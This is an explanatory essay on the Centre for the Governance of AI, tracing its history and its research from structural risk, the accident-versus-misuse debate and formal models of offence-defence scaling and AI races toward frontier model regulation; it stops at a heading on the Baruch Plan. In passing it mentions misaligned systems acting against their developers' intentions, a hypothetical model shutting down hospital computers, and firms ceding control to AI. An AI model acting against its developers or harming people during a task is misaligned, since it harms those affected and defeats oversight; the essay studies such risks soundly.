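# How the Centre for the Governance of AI moved from structural risk to frontier model regulation

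## What is the Centre for the Governance of AI?

The Centre for the Governance of AI, usually called GovAI, is a non-profit research organisation with its main office in London. Its researchers study how governments, companies and international bodies could manage advanced artificial intelligence. They also advise some of those institutions and train newcomers to the field. The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded GovAI, and Ben Garfinkel now leads it. Philanthropic donors fund its work.

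### From Yale to London

GovAI began as a university research group and changed its name and legal form several times. It traces its history to the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which started at Yale in 2016, and the Governance of AI Program, which started at Oxford in 2017. Garfinkel was a founding member of the Yale group, and Dafoe had a post at each university for a time. The host of a 2017 conference in Boston introduced Dafoe as an assistant professor of political science at Yale and a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Bostrom had written a well-known book on machine superintelligence.

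In 2018 the Oxford programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI, still inside the Future of Humanity Institute, with Dafoe as director. GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* lists a core team of five full-time researchers, plus two project managers, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, who together filled one and a half full-time posts. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, a podcast interview from about the same time, Dafoe spoke of "almost a dozen" people, a looser count that probably includes affiliates. GovAI's website dates its founding to 2018, when the Centre got its name, while Garfinkel, writing at the start of 2026, counted ten years back to the Yale group.

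GovAI left Oxford University in 2021 and became a non-profit, which gave it more flexibility. By then Dafoe had moved to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to run a team on long-term strategy and governance. He stayed on as GovAI's president and adviser, while Garfinkel began running it day to day as acting director. Garfinkel is now executive director, and GovAI's *Team* page lists Dafoe as an outside affiliate who works on strategy and governance at Google DeepMind.

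GovAI left the University of Oxford in 2021 but did not become legally independent until 2024, so the usual phrase "independent since 2021" is slightly inaccurate. In between, it operated under a fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, an established charity that lent it legal status and handled its administration. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the organisation finished separating from Effective Ventures in 2024, when it set up an American charity with a British subsidiary. Its staff stayed in the city of Oxford until April 2025, when the British office moved to King's Cross in central London because managers wanted to be nearer to policymakers and to a larger pool of recruits.

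GovAI's staff grew quickly over the same years. It had about 20 people at the start of 2024, 25 in May according to its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), and 30 full-time staff at the end of the year. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, with six more due to join in January 2026. The team page in November 2026 listed about 60 people, excluding affiliates and board members.

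These figures are not all comparable, because the totals from 2024 onwards include visiting researchers and a large administrative staff, which the 2018 figure of five did not. The best comparison is probably with the size of the research team, which grew from 11 to 17 during 2025. By that measure, GovAI has a bit more than three times as many researchers as in 2018, rather than the eight times implied by comparing five with 40.

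### Research, advice and training

GovAI says on its website that it mainly studies the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security, now and in more extreme future cases. Most of its research covers four topics: how developers can make responsible decisions, how governments can regulate developers, what international coordination can do, and how access to computing power shapes outcomes. GovAI also supports some work on unemployment, inequality, privacy and unaccountable corporate power.

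GovAI's research is broader than those headings suggest. In 2025 Luca Righetti, a GovAI researcher, built a simple model that estimates the risk of a bioterrorist attack from tests of an AI system's biological capabilities. His colleague Amelia Michael found that a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre would cost about the same in total in the United States as in the United Arab Emirates, so cheap construction does not seem to explain why American firms want to build in the Gulf. Another project, a randomised controlled trial of AI tools for legal work, found productivity gains of 34 to 140% on most of the tasks.

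GovAI advises governments and AI companies. In 2023 it wrote memos for British officials and seconded researchers to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Anderljung later served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For companies, GovAI researchers comment on safety frameworks, documents in which a developer names the point at which its systems would pose an unacceptable risk and commits to policies for staying below it.

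Training has grown fastest. GovAI runs a three-month fellowship, in which each participant carries out a supervised research project, and a one-year visiting post called the Research Scholar programme. The fellowship took 12 people in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 36 in 2024. The annual report gives two figures for 2025, 81 in the main text and 74 in the director's foreword, both more than double the 2024 number. Applications rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. About 60% of former fellows hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish, and recent ones have joined organisations including the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. GovAI's influence is therefore hard to judge from its publications alone, since many of the people it trained now work in the bodies that write the rules or the companies that must follow them. Leung, who was project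 manager in 2018, is now chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the British prime minister's adviser on AI.

For 2026, GovAI planned a permanent office in Washington, around 100 fellows, and a research team 25–50% larger. It planned to keep its existing teams on company risk management, threat modelling (working out in detail how an AI system could contribute to an attack), American policy and the economics of AI. It also planned to study newer subjects, including the use of AI by states and their militaries and the effects of automating AI research.

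### How AI governance differs from AI safety

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), the research agenda that set out the Centre's subject, distinguishes AI governance from AI safety, which outsiders often take for the same thing. Safety covers technical questions about how to build AI, while governance covers the institutions and wider setting in which people build and use it. Dafoe wrote that governance should raise the odds that the people who build and use advanced AI have the goals, incentives, time, training, resources and organisational support to do so for everyone's benefit.

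Suppose engineers find a reliable method for checking whether a powerful model will follow instructions, and the check takes six months. Finding the method is safety work. Governance concerns whether a company will spend the six months when a competitor is close behind it, and what law, agreement or custom would lead it to do so. Dafoe expected the danger from badly designed systems to be much greater if laboratories and countries were racing, because safety measures probably take time and money.

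AI governance and AI safety still overlap, and the 2018 distinction between them is best read as one about where a researcher looks first. Dafoe included a chapter on AI safety in his governance agenda because which rules can work depends partly on technical facts. For example, if outsiders cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one, an agreement to build only safe systems is very hard to check. Researchers at GovAI have since used the label "technical AI governance" for technical analysis and tools that help people carry out governance.

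### Some basic terms

In the late 2010s, writers on AI policy commonly divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). *Misuse risk* is the risk that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, such as by faking a video to cause political disruption. *Accident risk* is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division missed harms that come from the incentives and environment people face, and they called the risk of such harms *structural risk*.

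Economists use the term *negative externality* for a harm that falls on people other than those responsible for it, as when a factory's smoke drifts over a neighbouring town. The factory's owner does not suffer the harm and so has too little reason to prevent it. Dafoe classed all the catastrophic risks in his agenda as negative externalities. He considered them especially hard to manage because they could be extreme, are difficult to predict, and would spread across borders and generations.

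The later work uses more technical terms. A *foundation model* is an AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. The language model GPT-3 is an early example. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) built its proposals around the most capable foundation models. *Training compute* is the number of calculations used to train a model. Regulators can measure it before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a rough sign of how capable the model is likely to be, because better data or a better algorithm can produce a strong model from fewer calculations.

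A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A model has *open weights* when its developer puts those numbers online for anyone to download. People can then run and modify their own copies, and the developer has no practical way to take them back. (Anderljung and colleagues call this "open-source", though many programmers keep that word for software with fewer restrictions on its use.)

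An *evaluation* is a systematic test of what a model can do, how it behaves or what effects it may have. The evaluations that matter most in GovAI's later work test for dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. *Licensing* means requiring developers to get a government's permission before they train or release certain models. It is unrelated to the software licence that may come with a downloaded model.

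### The 2018 agenda and the 2023 paper

In 2018 Dafoe named four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. One was a totalitarian government that AI-assisted surveillance and persuasion would make very hard to dislodge. Another was war between great powers, perhaps by miscalculation. The others were superhuman systems whose aims do not match human values, and a gradual loss of what people care about as competition repeatedly forces them to trade it for power or wealth. Only the risk from mismatched aims starts with a fault in an AI system, and Dafoe expected a race to build AI to make that risk worse too. He thought the right institutions could radically reduce all four risks.

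Five years later, Anderljung and colleagues wrote about a much narrower subject, "frontier AI models", which they defined as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, through misuse or accident. They called for safety standards for the developers of such models, ways for regulators to see what those developers are doing, and ways to make them comply. They considered licensing as one option. Their paper is largely about what a company should have to do before it releases a model, whereas the 2018 agenda is largely about relations between states, firms and publics.

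That contrast needs some qualification. The 2023 paper was not a statement by GovAI alone. Four of its 24 authors listed the Centre as an affiliation, while others worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks, and not every author endorsed every claim. The paper also presented frontier regulation as one part of a wider set of policies. The early Centre worked on misuse too. Its own list of work for 2018 includes *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a long report on the subject, alongside Dafoe's agenda. Leung and Anderljung, the two project managers in 2018, were both among the six lead authors in 2023, when Leung was at OpenAI.

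Still, the 2018 agenda and the 2023 regulation paper address different problems and propose that different actors deal with them. What changed between the two, and why?

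## What is a structural risk from AI?

The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe called a risk from AI structural when it would largely remain even if any one of the people involved behaved better. They set out the idea in February 2019 in a short article for *Lawfare*, an American publication on law and national security. By then, governments had published nearly 20 national AI plans. The two worried that such plans would cover too few problems and consider too few remedies.

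### The last step in a causal chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that people who divide risks into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step before the harm, where they find a culprit or a faulty system. These people then propose remedies for that step, such as an ethics code for engineers, a ban on an obviously dangerous device, or punishment for the culprit. But the chain of causes is often much longer, and a government could intervene at many earlier points.

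They illustrated this with the railways of 1914. On one prominent account of the First World War, European armies depended on railway schedules that interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Governments that mainly wanted to defend themselves, but were unsure what their neighbours intended, therefore made decisions that helped start and widen the war. Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered. If the account is right, the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so an investigator looking only for misuse or malfunction would miss how the railways contributed to the war.

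Zwetsloot and Dafoe borrowed a distinction from social science between agency, meaning what a person or group does, and structure, meaning the situation in which they do it. If the risk would have been much lower had the malicious user lacked a motive or access, or had the careless engineer been patient and competent, the problem lay with that person. They argued that in many situations the risk would have been about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

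The test applies to the level of risk, which is easy to confuse with the cause of a particular disaster. Keeping one skier off a mountain may prevent an avalanche that day, but the slope remains just as dangerous for the next skier.

### AI's effect on structure

AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took their main example from nuclear strategy. Deterrence depends on each nuclear state being able to strike back after an attack (a second-strike capability). States protect this capability partly by hiding their missiles and submarines. AI could help a rival process enough sensor data to find and destroy them. A government that feared this would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, before it lost its weapons, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI would have made the resulting war more likely, even if no AI system was used in it. Zwetsloot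 and Dafoe did not claim that this scenario was probable, only that it deserved attention.

They saw a similar danger in cyber operations, where many analysts expected AI to help attackers more than defenders. States already have reasons to break into each other's networks before a crisis starts, and an advantage for attackers would give them another. The remaining examples were economic. AI may favour big companies by increasing returns to scale, encourage employers to replace workers with machines, and make personal data easier to collect and sell. The article groups harms as different as nuclear war and market concentration only because of how they come about.

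### Structure's effect on AI

The situation can also change how people build and use AI, including in cases that look like simple accidents. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe replied that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the braking off. By their account, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressures.

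This account closely matches a late 2018 Business Insider investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. A member of Uber's product team had asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days later, several engineers said by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. The timing suggests a connection, but the engineers gave safety as their reason. They thought sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers, and they relied on the human operator to handle real emergencies. Some employees believed managers wanted a smoother ride for the chief executive, while others blamed poor communication between teams.

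The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), nine months after the *Lawfare* article. The NTSB found that Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the hardest braking Uber allowed it could no longer prevent a collision. It then waited another second to brake, because Uber was worried about false alarms.

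So it is doubtful that Uber's own emergency braking system would have prevented the crash. The case is much stronger for the emergency brake that Volvo had built into the car, which was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, and its brake avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. But Uber and Volvo both said the brake was disabled because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands.

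The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. One person's better behaviour might therefore have saved Herzberg. However, the NTSB also said that long lapses of attention are typical when people supervise automation, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier.

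Whether the Uber crash passes the structural test depends on who counts as the agent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote of changing "one agent" but didn't say how large an agent could be. If the agent is an individual, the risk looks structural, because a different operator would have left the risk on later drives much the same. But a more careful company would have removed much of that risk, so it looks more like an ordinary failure of agency if a company can count as one agent.

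The same pressure is harder to relieve among states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so and gained an advantage from their speed. He knew that such weapons could fail, but in a close enough contest a state might feel it had to accept that risk. Within a country, a legislature can change every company's incentives at once through regulation and liability law, provided regulators have enough money and skill. No comparable authority exists above states, so they would have to agree on the problem and the limits themselves, then find technical means to monitor those limits and political means to punish violators.

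Zwetsloot and Dafoe still thought cooperation was possible, and pointed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. They also wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers working on AI risk, because these scholars study how wars and other bad outcomes can happen without anyone wanting them. Much of GovAI's early research was of this kind.

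### Three views of advanced AI

In September 2020 Dafoe connected structural risk to a disagreement about what advanced AI will be like. Many people who worry about the long-term future take what he called the superintelligence perspective, in which an AI agent has cognitive abilities vastly greater than a human's. He also described an ecology perspective, in which the world contains a great variety of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. Together or with human help, these systems can do things that people otherwise could not. In the third, the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and even mundane systems could change wages, military power or the cost of surveillance.

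Dafoe thought that for someone who expects a single superintelligence, it made sense to concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it and to help them with their safety expertise and culture. Structural risk is so prominent on the ecology and general-purpose-technology perspectives because on those views there is no such obvious place to prevent disaster. His example was the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing, blitzkrieg and climate change. It is hard to blame any of these on one negligent or malicious person, or to find a moment when a more careful engineer could have stopped them. The harms were spread across many people and often came long after the decisions that led to them.

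Structural causes also matter from the superintelligence perspective, because the laboratories may be racing each other. Dafoe wanted researchers to prepare for all three views rather than choose between them. He also argued that an indirect cause can deserve as much attention as a direct one, just as reducing smoking can do more against cancer than investing in chemotherapy. Mass surveillance or a breakdown of trust between states could make people less able to deal with a threat to civilisation, even if neither would end civilisation by itself.

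### A class of risks or a way of looking at them?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structure a "perspective" in 2019, and Dafoe called it a "lens" in 2020. Dafoe's 2019 slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, list eight "structural sources of risk", including competitive incentives, unclear responsibility, high uncertainty and irreversible achievements. All eight are reasons why harm might happen. Earlier in the slides, he lists the same eight as features that make AI hard to govern.

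Other writers turned the perspective into a category of risk. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an article on the EU's AI law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks, and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the last. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides severe risks into misuse, misalignment (roughly, an AI system acting against its developers' intentions), mistakes and structural risks, then concentrates on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment. That focus is sensible for engineers, but a reader who sees structural risks listed separately could easily miss that competition may be one reason a company releases a misaligned system.

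Sam Clarke, a researcher at GovAI, and Jess Whittlestone, another AI policy researcher, tried to clear up the confusion in a forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022). They argued that structural risk is primarily a perspective on risks, with no fixed list of members. Anyone can examine any risk for structural causes, so they thought it made little sense to ask what share of the existential risk from AI is structural. They suggested asking how important those causes are for a particular risk, and how much a change in incentives would reduce it. Many of their points came from a talk by Zwetsloot, so this is probably close to what he had meant.

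They still found it useful to name two groups of risks, which follow the two directions in the 2019 article:

- *AI risks with structural causes* include the Uber crash, and the spread of models that people can misuse because researchers gain reputation by publishing them.
- *"Non-AI" risks partly caused by AI* include nuclear war after AI has exposed hidden weapons. The final harm need not involve an AI system.

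Both groups overlap with misuse and accidents, but each also includes cases without malice or incompetence, such as companies gradually handing control to AI systems to avoid falling behind.

Clarke later came to doubt the whole scheme. In a comment under the post, he wrote that the label mostly adds unnecessary and confusing abstraction. In his view, things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture of them. One could call a risk structural when incentives are "mostly" responsible, but he thought it unclear what "mostly" would mean. He doubted the vocabulary more than the idea, since he still counted incentives among the causes people should consider.

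In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) wrote that most existential risk ("x-risk") from AI is structural, as with climate change. He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stopped them, because people will often accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He objected to calling the result an accident because that suggests nobody could have foreseen it, which understates the developers' responsibility. He also rejected "misuse" because it suggests that someone intended the harm, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

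Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" often does imply blame when a company releases a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. "Structural" sounded to him much more like a claim that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger accepted this as a good point about rhetoric, but he still thought structural risk was often the better description. He worried that people who avoid the term would simply tell developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

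Shah's point is a good one, and it shows that the structural test can identify changes that would reduce a risk but cannot settle who is to blame. Uber's engineers could have been under pressure from above and still have been responsible for a bad decision. Dafoe's 2020 definition of an accident also avoids part of Krueger's complaint, since it covers unintended harms that developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, defended the old pair of terms on practical grounds. Newcomers tend to assume that a warning about AI catastrophe must be about villains, so he wanted a short way to say that the people who switched on the system never wanted the outcome. Krueger replied that a side effect people knew about is not an accident.

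A year later, Kilian (2024), a researcher at the Transformative Futures Institute, sorted structural risks into three categories in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*. The first, "antecedent structural causes", covers cases such as a company releasing an unsafe model before testing it thoroughly because a competitor is close. The second, "antecedent AI system causes", covers AI systems that change society, such as social media algorithms that polarise voters. The third, "deleterious feedback loops", is Kilian's main addition to the 2019 scheme. In one example, companies speed up to stay ahead of each other, governments invest more because they fear foreign rivals, and the extra money speeds the companies up further.

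The feedback loops improve on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, which described the two directions of influence separately and said little about how one affects the other. The scheme is less successful at sorting risks. Kilian puts the use of AI to design a biological weapon in the second category, although most people would call it a textbook case of misuse. He admits that the classification is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", because each interaction sets off others, and that structural risks are clearer as a perspective. Structural risk may be too broad a class to exclude much, since it includes bioweapons, elections and arms races.

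### A laboratory that skips its tests

The company in Kilian's first category might plan a month of safety tests for a new model, then skip them after learning that a rival will release a similar model next week. If a criminal then uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, the harm is misuse, and if the model shuts down those computers while carrying out a harmless instruction, the harm is an accident. In both cases the harm is also structural, because competitive pressure led the company to skip the tests.

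The structural test may not give a firm answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each untested release has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, each tested release has a 0.5% chance, and the chances are independent. If two laboratories both skip their tests, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. If one of them tests, the chance falls to about 2.5%, so one agent's better behaviour removes more than a third of the risk.

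If there are ten laboratories and all of them skip their tests, the chance is about 18.3%. If one careful laboratory runs its tests, the chance falls only to 17%, and if all ten do, it falls to about 4.9%. The careful laboratory has done the same thing as before, but the risk is much more structural because there are more competitors.

The effect of one laboratory slowing down also depends on how its rivals react. If there are two laboratories and the second was hurrying only because of the first, one decision to slow down could lead both to test, and the chance would fall to about 1%. If customers instead leave the careful laboratory for a rival that hasn't tested its model, more people will be relying on the riskier model, and the first laboratory's caution may reduce the risk by less than calculated. An analyst would need to know all this to judge how structural the risk was, which is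 a matter of degree.

Structural risk is therefore better understood as a way of analysing any risk than as a class of risks. Race dynamics, for example, can make ordinary misuse and accidents more likely, and listing structural risk separately tends to obscure that. The name is still useful for a smaller group of harms that involve neither bad intent nor a faulty system, such as a war that begins because both sides fear losing their hidden weapons. Anyone who looked only for misuse and accidents would miss these harms.

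A later GovAI paper on misuse and accidents involving dangerous models could still be about structural risk in the 2019 sense. It would need to examine why a developer would skip the tests, and propose something that would change that choice for the developer and its rivals.

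## What did GovAI study from 2018 to 2022?

From 2018 to 2022, GovAI mostly studied why states and companies might race to build or use dangerous AI, and what might persuade them to hold back. Its researchers used formal models, historical cases and surveys. They wrote less often about misuse, technical standards and existing law.

### The 2018 agenda

Dafoe divided AI governance research into three clusters and compared them to parts of building a new city. The *technical landscape* covers what AI systems could do, how soon, and how hard they are to make safe, and corresponds to the price and strength of steel. *AI politics* covers firms, governments, publics and researchers, and corresponds to the competing motives of developers, residents and businesses. *Ideal governance* covers the institutions people would build if they could cooperate well enough, and corresponds to the city's master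 plan. Dafoe called this last cluster the least developed, both in his agenda and in the field.

Most of the ways Dafoe's four catastrophes could happen involve politics. Autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule more robust by letting a dictator repress people without the consent of soldiers, who have sometimes refused to take part. A state that expects its rival to gain a first-strike advantage might start a great-power war before that happens. Competition makes the other two catastrophes, misaligned superhuman AI and the erosion of human values, more likely. Dafoe also named a neglected class of "AI systemic risks", which emerge from many agents competing and cooperating, without any accident or misuse. Six months later, he and Zwetsloot developed much the same idea, calling it structural risk.

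The agenda's most useful link between engineering and politics is the "safety production function". In economics, a production function relates inputs such as labour and machines to output. Dafoe's version relates an AI system's safety to the computing power, money, talent and evaluation time that go into it, to limits on what the system can do, and to customs that encourage people to report risks. Ordinary institutions may cope if developers can make a system much safer with little loss of performance, and if a small lead over rivals is worth little. But if safety requires a large loss of performance and a small lead brings great power, careful developers will lose to careless ones, and governments may need far more drastic arrangements.

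Nobody knew the shape of this function. Dafoe set out views on which safety would add 1–10%, 10–100%, or more than 100% to the cost of developing a system. In the middle range, safety depends heavily on developers' incentives. Companies already have good reasons to build bridges that stay up, but AI developers might lack similar reasons to make their systems safe, especially if they have no recoverable accidents to learn from first.

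Dafoe wrote little about how a government might regulate an AI company. In just over 50 pages, he spent a few lines on domestic regulation, in a short passage on public opinion where he worried about "overly reactive" rules. He spent about a page on third-party standards, verification and enforcement as ways for states to escape an arms race. He described four kinds of international body. The weakest would only set safety standards, which he thought feasible and "almost certainly worth pursuing". A stronger one would also check compliance and authorise sanctions, a still stronger one would enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would hold a monopoly on the dangerous technology.

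GovAI's researchers worked on many of these questions. GovAI's list of publications for 2018 includes an index of countries' AI potential, which Jeffrey Ding built to assess China's, and the results of a 2016 survey that asked machine-learning researchers when AI would exceed human performance. By 2021 GovAI was also publishing on economics, cryptography and "cooperative AI", the study of how AI could help people and machines find common ground. Four studies illustrate the methods.

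### Attack and defence when both sides invest more

The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Many scholars think that states arm faster and strike sooner when attacking is easier, though others dispute this. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the balance changes when both sides invest more. This matters for AI because software is cheap to copy, so AI may greatly expand the capabilities that attackers and defenders already have.

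Some earlier definitions assumed that, to win, an attacker had to spend a fixed multiple of what the defender spent. If an attacker needed $3 million to beat a defender who had spent $1 million, it would need $6 million to beat one who had spent $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe dropped this assumption and wrote the attacker's expected success as a function of both investments. They then raised the total investment while holding the ratio constant.

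Their cyber model concerns *zero days*, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, at random and independently. The attacker's expected number of zero days, S, is the number it finds multiplied by the share that the defender has missed:

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

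In their invasion model, an attacker can strike at several points along a front. To break through at any point, the attacker needs a much larger force than the defender has there, but only so many troops can usefully fight in one place. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its troops at a few points.

The table applies both models to cases where the two sides invest equally. It assumes ten flaws in the software and ten points along the front. At each point, an attacker needs more than twice the defender's force, and neither side can use more than one unit of troops.

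| Investment by each side | Force that breaks through | Zero days the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A defender with one unit of troops can put only 0.1 at each of ten points, and the attacker easily overwhelms one of them. With five units, it can put 0.5 at each point, and even the densest attack fails. In the software model, if each side finds one of ten flaws, they will probably find different ones, but a defender that finds all ten leaves the attacker none to exploit.

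Garfinkel and Dafoe called this *offensive-then-defensive scaling* and gave sufficient conditions for it. Full defensive coverage at any point must stop an attack there, and enough investment must buy full coverage everywhere. At lower levels of investment, the attacker must be able to find a gap, and getting through one must be worth something.

Missile defence probably fails these conditions, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before there were enough to form a wall around a ship. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, about two of ten missiles get past ten interceptors, and about 20 of 100 get past 100. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

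The models describe the shape of a curve but not a country's position on it. A government might learn from this paper that automated bug-finding would help attackers and then defenders, but it would still not know whether the attackers' advantage had already peaked. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect ambiguous, because automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders. The simple model does not include new flaws, but they thought defence would win in the long run if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

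It also treats a flaw as closed once anyone on the defending side has found it, which is optimistic for a hospital or small firm that installs updates months late. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites the 2019 result in a study of such "trailing-edge" organisations. In the model used in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the attackers' AI also makes the defenders' AI less effective. This effect grows as defenders rely more on AI, so investing heavily in defence may be less decisive than the 2019 models imply.

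In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, first circulated in 2021, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) argued that states do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage. When defence is strong, states can deter attacks cheaply. When offence is very strong, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less costly. In between, states have to pay for large forces to keep the peace. A shift towards offence could therefore make states better or worse off, depending on the starting balance, so even a reliable forecast that AI would favour attackers would not settle how worried to be.

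### A race to deploy a risky technology

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) asked when competing states would deploy a technology before learning to use it safely. They built a game in which two states try to win a decisive advantage, and either can cause a disaster that harms both.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In each round it can wait, or it can deploy any version of the technology up to its level. A more capable version is more likely to win, but a version close to the limit of the state's knowledge is more likely to cause a disaster. At the end of the round, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it with no risk of disaster.

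The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 in a disaster. The number e measures *enmity*, or how much a state minds its rival winning. It lies between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

In one of their examples, the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and enmity is fairly low at 0.3. Each state has a 25% chance of learning enough to move up each round. A level-1 version fails harmlessly half the time, a level-2 version only 5% of the time. A state that deploys a version one level below its knowledge has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Stafford and colleagues then varied the risk from deploying the most capable version a state can build:

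- Below about 17%, both states always deploy their most capable version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader deploys a weaker, safer version. If the laggard catches up, both deploy their most capable version.
- Above about 20%, both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version.

The rules of the game then give the chance that the whole race ends in disaster:

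| Risk each time a state deploys its most capable version | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|
| 22% | 3.7% |
| 18% | 9.4% |
| 16% | 17.1% |

When deploying the best version of the technology carries a 22% risk of disaster, the states are too frightened to use it. The laggard has a 43% chance of catching up before the leader masters the technology, and a tied race has an 8.7% chance of disaster, so the risk from a tied race is 3.7%. When the best version carries a 16% risk, the leader deploys it immediately and accepts the full risk. The laggard's attempts and later rounds add a little more.

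So engineers who cut the risk of each attempt from 22% to 16% would make disaster more than four times as likely. Even if they cut it almost to 5%, the lowest the example allows, the total risk of disaster would stay above 5%. This is *risk compensation*, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more recklessly. It happens less when enmity is high, because the states are already willing to deploy their best version, so making it safer mostly reduces the danger.

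Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A laggard that is far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can match its rival with a version it understands fairly well. The danger comes from a laggard that is slightly behind, hates to lose, and has a version that might win if it takes the risk now.

If two tied states wait for mastery, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is e/2, where e is the level of enmity. Deploying the weaker version ends the race with probability p and causes a disaster with probability d. A state gains by deploying only if p × e/2 is greater than d. If p is 20% and d is 1%, both states will wait as long as enmity is no higher than 0.1.

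Of the four studies, this one is the most clearly about structural risk, because the two states may cause a disaster even though both understand the danger and neither wants one.

The model is limited as a guide to policy, partly because nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. Stafford and colleagues also assumed that learning happens at a fixed speed and takes no resources, and where the game had several stable outcomes, they studied the one with the least risk. Their results held under some changes to the model, such as adding more competitors or letting a disaster harm only the state that caused it.

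They warned against concluding that other countries should help a laggard catch up or a leader pull ahead. Reducing enmity seemed a better first choice, because enmity was the only factor that never lowered risk as it increased. They also suggested that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a small safety improvement until it can reduce the danger substantially. A companion paper, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), modelled a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In some races, such a pact can sustain itself without an outside enforcer.

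### The Baruch Plan

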